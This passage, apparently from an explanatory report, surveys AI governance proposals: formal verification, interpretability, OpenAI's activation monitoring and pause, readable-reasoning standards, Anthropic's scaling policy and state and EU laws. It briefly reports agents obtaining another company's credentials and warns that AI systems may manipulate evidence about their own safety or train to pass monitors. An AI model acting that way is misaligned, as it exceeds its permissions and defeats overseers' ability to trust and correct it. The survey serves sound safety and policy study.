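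Alfonseca and colleagues start a related argument from the fact that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, points out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Omohundro makes a similar point in a comment on Dickson's article, saying that engineers should design systems so that people can verify their safety.

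### What better AI provers change

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: finding a useful algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that it meets the specification. In 2023 they considered the last two steps the hard ones. People had proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, was correct, but only with "gargantuan effort". An AI system that Meta built in 2022 could prove 82.6% of the theorems in a standard collection, but people had already proved them all.

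By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and proof-checking software had confirmed some of the results. Proving a large program correct is a different task, but it draws on many of the same skills. Dickson, who expected AI to be of little help with formal verification until it was too late, now looks too pessimistic about software. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect verification to take less work with use, because developers could apply the same specifications to each new system. That would be valuable if new systems arrived every few weeks.

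Better provers help much less with Dickson's main objection, because finding proofs faster does not supply the missing facts about human bodies. They also cannot make up for a specification that leaves out the real danger. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest proving that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. That would close many routes into a system, but it would not stop an intruder who had valid credentials, and OpenAI's agents obtained some of Hugging Face's credentials.

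The hardest thing to specify is what people want from a successor. Developers could prove that a research agent stays within its computing budget, but Pachocki worries more about whether a system will act reasonably in situations its developers did not foresee. The highest level of specification that Dalrymple and colleagues describe would cover this, but it would have to encode everything people might want in every context. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of writing specifications, with AI's help, so writing them would speed up less than the proofs.

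## What should developers and governments do while systems stay opaque?

Developers cannot yet read a model's aims or prove that its successor will behave well. People who accept this still disagree about what developers should hold off on until they can. Amodei would delay very little and wants to speed up interpretability research instead. Pachocki would let training advance only as fast as developers' confidence in their checks grows. Supporters of a ban want nobody to build superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people could control it. The laws passed so far let a company use a model it does not understand. For models used only inside the company, they rely mainly on reports that no outsider verifies.

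### Buying time for interpretability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei asks AI companies to put more resources into interpretability research and universities to join in, since much of the work needs little computing power. He opposes laws that would make companies scan their models' internals, because the methods are so new that nobody knows what such a law should require. He would instead make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and outsiders could see which ones were being careful.

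He also supports restricting exports of advanced chips to China. He argues that if democracies led by one or two years, they could spend part of that lead getting interpretability to work before they built the most powerful systems. If China and the United States reached such systems at the same time, he expects their rivalry would make any slowdown essentially impossible.

A lead gives researchers more time only if the companies that hold it agree to wait, and export controls don't slow American companies that are racing one another. The lead could also shrink. If Chinese developers' research became twice as fast, a lead of 12 months at today's pace would become a lead of six months.

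### Slowing training to match the checks

Pachocki argues that developers must scale their systems only as far as their confidence in safety allows. That confidence could come from monitoring and alignment tests as well as from interpretability. He wants companies' voluntary safety policies to become mandatory minimum standards that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce. Until then, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

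After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August.

The company also built a new monitoring system. Detectors read a model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and its readable reasoning. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. A rival that skipped it could therefore do about 20% more of that work on the same computers, but this is a much smaller disadvantage than stopping the work would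 be.

OpenAI released Astra in September even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment check that such models must pass before staff can use them. The company also promised not to accept further loss of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it had new ways to show that alignment generalises. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI did not explain how it might define that limit.

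Outsiders cannot hold a company to a limit that nobody has stated. Mandatory standards would solve this, but nobody has agreed on what result would make a model safe enough to scale further, which is the same problem Amodei raised with compulsory scans.

### A standard for readable reasoning

After the reports about Astra, Kokotajlo proposed a narrower measure, an industry standard for keeping models' reasoning readable. He told Pachocki that it would take "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will, as Kahn reports. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for recursive self-improvement, also wants companies to agree on shared limits, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

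Companies already had a voluntary norm for keeping models' reasoning readable. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, published an issue brief also called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The Forum recommends that developers publish monitorability results and avoid training the chain of thought to look good. It also recommends that they prefer designs that need written reasoning for long series of steps, at least until interpretability offers similar insight. Until then, developers would rely on readable text instead of an understanding of the model's mechanisms. But the Forum adds that other considerations may override its advice, so a company could follow the norm and still release a model that was much harder to read.

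A binding standard could lock in a weak measure. If it required a minimum score on today's tests, developers might train models to pass them without making the models easier to monitor. A ban on looped designs would not cover the improvements in pretraining that also let models reason without text. The Forum notes that process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps as well as good answers, may improve safety but can involve training the chain of thought. A strict rule against such training would forbid it.

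The Forum deals with this by making its preference for readable designs temporary. A standard could also specify how much planted misbehaviour a developer's monitors must catch and let the developer choose the method. Developers could then switch to white-box monitoring if it became better than reading text. Someone independent would have to plant the misbehaviour and keep changing it, or developers would learn to pass this test too.

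### Watching and constraining automated research

Chan and colleagues want governments to understand how AI companies do research, even if nobody can explain the models. Their first priority is standard reporting, in which companies would tell governments and auditors what share of research AI contributes, how fast software is becoming more efficient, and how they divide spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research. Those figures would help economists estimate r, the returns to research effort. Companies would also report how they decide to give AI systems more research work, and any incidents involving systems used internally.

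Governments could go further and require outside evaluation before a company uses a system internally. They could also place auditors inside companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places inspectors at power stations.

The second priority is to develop ways to slow or steer an intelligence explosion. Governments might let automated research continue only with adequate monitoring, or limit how much capabilities can increase in a given period. They could also require companies to test such systems on networks with no outside connection, and prepare to pause particular research jobs in data centres.

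Limiting the pace would help even if nobody's tools improved, because people would have longer to check each generation. In the earlier calculation, people had a 50% chance of removing a flaw in each generation, and the chance that the current system had a flaw levelled off at about 9%. If haste cuts the chance of removal to 10%, the chance of a flaw levels off at 33%.

The third priority is preparation. Chan and colleagues want emergency plans, better medical defences against engineered diseases, and AI tools that help citizens detect and contest unlawful uses of AI. They argue that governments have to prepare these before an intelligence explosion starts, because it would move faster than ordinary lawmaking.

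### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 Hinton, Bengio and others signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published the statement.

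Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, had made a longer case that year in an essay, *Keep the Future Human*. He would let companies keep developing AI tools but stop them from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. Governments would enforce this partly by capping the computing power a company could use to train or run a model.

Regulators can measure computing power without understanding the model, so a cap on it could work while systems stay opaque. But the cap would become less effective as software improved. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as in the example Chan and colleagues use, the same amount of computing power achieves about six times as much after a year and 40 times as much after two. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap to maintain its effect, and each reduction would affect more companies.

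AI researchers also disagree so much that they might never reach a consensus, which would make the ban permanent. The ban's supporters can answer that people who want to build something so dangerous should have to convince everyone else. The table compares what each proposal would delay and what would end the delay.

| Proposal | What would wait | What would end the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The most powerful systems, if democracies have a lead to spend | Interpretability on a firmer footing |
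| Standard for readable reasoning | Designs that hide reasoning | Interpretability that offers similar insight |
| Pachocki | Further scaling | Enough confidence in alignment and monitoring |
| Chan and colleagues | Expansion of automated research, if governments choose to limit it | Adequate safeguards, such as robust monitoring |
| Ban on superintelligence | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus on control, and public support |

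### What Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic once had a commitment that resembled Pachocki's proposal. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not have adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. In the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company recommends safeguards for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research.

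Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are containing the risks, it will delay until its own efforts match theirs.

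A close race among secretive companies would meet neither condition, and the pressure to cut corners is greatest in such a race. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause at any time, but the policy would not require it to pause in that situation. The company revised the threshold again in July and acknowledged that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The new policy does improve disclosure. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover any internal model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must seek outside review if a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. It also warns that once models are that capable, AI systems may produce much of the evidence about their own safety, and it wants developers to consider whether those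 systems have manipulated that evidence.

### How far the law reaches inside companies

Companies often give the AI systems they use internally more access and fewer safeguards than the versions they sell. These systems also produce no customer complaints or outside research that might alert a regulator. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how far the main laws cover these internal systems.

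| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | EU duties since August 2025 |
| Regular information about internal use | Confidential risk summaries every three months | Confidential risk summaries every three months | A general description of the company's safety process |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Varies with the incident |
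| Checks on the information | No independent verification | No independent verification | Regulators can request more documents |

Both state laws require large developers to review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Companies also decide for themselves which changes to a model are big enough to disclose. A company could retrain a model a little every day and treat each change as minor, even if together the changes made it far more capable. At the fast growth rate in Chan and colleagues' example, software could become more than 50 times better between one quarterly summary and the next.

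California's legislature weakened its bill before passing it. According to a State Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed internal risk assessments from the public disclosures and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, which could leave useful warnings unreported.

New York goes further in requiring large developers to register with the state. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write and enforce detailed rules. The department could use those rules to define the word "extensively".

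The EU's AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its own use, but exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think using AI to develop commercial models should not be exempt. This is open to argument, and *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines the arguments for and against applying the Act to internal use.

The EU requires much more once a company puts a model on the market. Companies that signed the code, including OpenAI, must then give the EU's AI Office a detailed report. As Constantin notes, the report must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can judge some of the evidence themselves. For a model that stays inside the company, officials mainly get the general description.

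Illinois has joined California and New York in regulating the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but Congress may soon override these state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would do so for three years. A Senate draft would also override them and would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Unless that power covered internal use, a company could still use a blocked model to build its successor.

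### The case against slowing down

Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. He expects that AI agents will soon be able to break into all but the most secure computer systems, and that people will need powerful, aligned AI to stop them. But he says this must not become an excuse for recklessness, and that people should use the best existing models to secure critical systems now.

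The argument that stronger AI would help with defence is much weaker for engineered diseases than for hacking. Chan and colleagues point out that AI can speed up both attack and defence in computer security. In biology, AI could help design viruses and vaccines equally fast, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

Rivals may not slow down, which is why Anthropic dropped its promise. OpenAI's two-week pause shows that one company can slow down briefly, but gives little evidence about whether it could do so for a year. Pachocki wants international coordination, and Chan and colleagues want research into how to verify that companies and countries are keeping to an agreement. Inspectors could find a large data centre more easily than a better training method, so verification may work best for limits on computing power.

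Governments could also abuse limits on AI research. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules might let a government slow down every company except one it favoured. Applying the same thresholds to all companies and using accredited auditors would make this harder. But strict rules for leading developers would affect only a few companies, and even an honest regulator would have to decide which of them could proceed. Leaving an intelligence explosion unregulated could also concentrate power in one company or state.

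Delay would also do harm. Chan and colleagues expect that an explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and some people would die waiting for them if it were delayed. Opponents of a pause add that it would confine safety researchers to weaker models and push development into secrecy or into countries with looser rules. Pachocki lends some support to the concern about weaker models, since he says that in his experience progress on alignment and monitoring has generally come along with progress in AI. He proposes combining slowdowns with automated alignment research, but this would reduce the harm from delay only if people could trust the research.

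### What would help without an explosion

Many of these measures would be worth having even if AI never improved faster than it does now. Better isolation, monitoring and incident reporting would help prevent or limit a repeat of the 2026 break-ins. Interpretability researchers have already traced faults to bad training data. Medical defences would save lives in a natural epidemic as well as in an attack.

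Amodei says all three of his measures are good ideas in their own right. This is easier to accept for research and disclosure than for export controls, which reduce chipmakers' sales and may encourage China to develop its own chips sooner.

Reporting on automated research would also be useful whether or not an intelligence explosion occurs. If progress stayed gradual, governments could use the figures to help show that stricter limits were unnecessary. A cap on how fast capabilities could grow is harder to justify without an explosion, because it would delay benefits to prevent an acceleration that would not have happened anyway. The case for banning superintelligence depends less on speed, since people could also lose control of a system that took decades to build.
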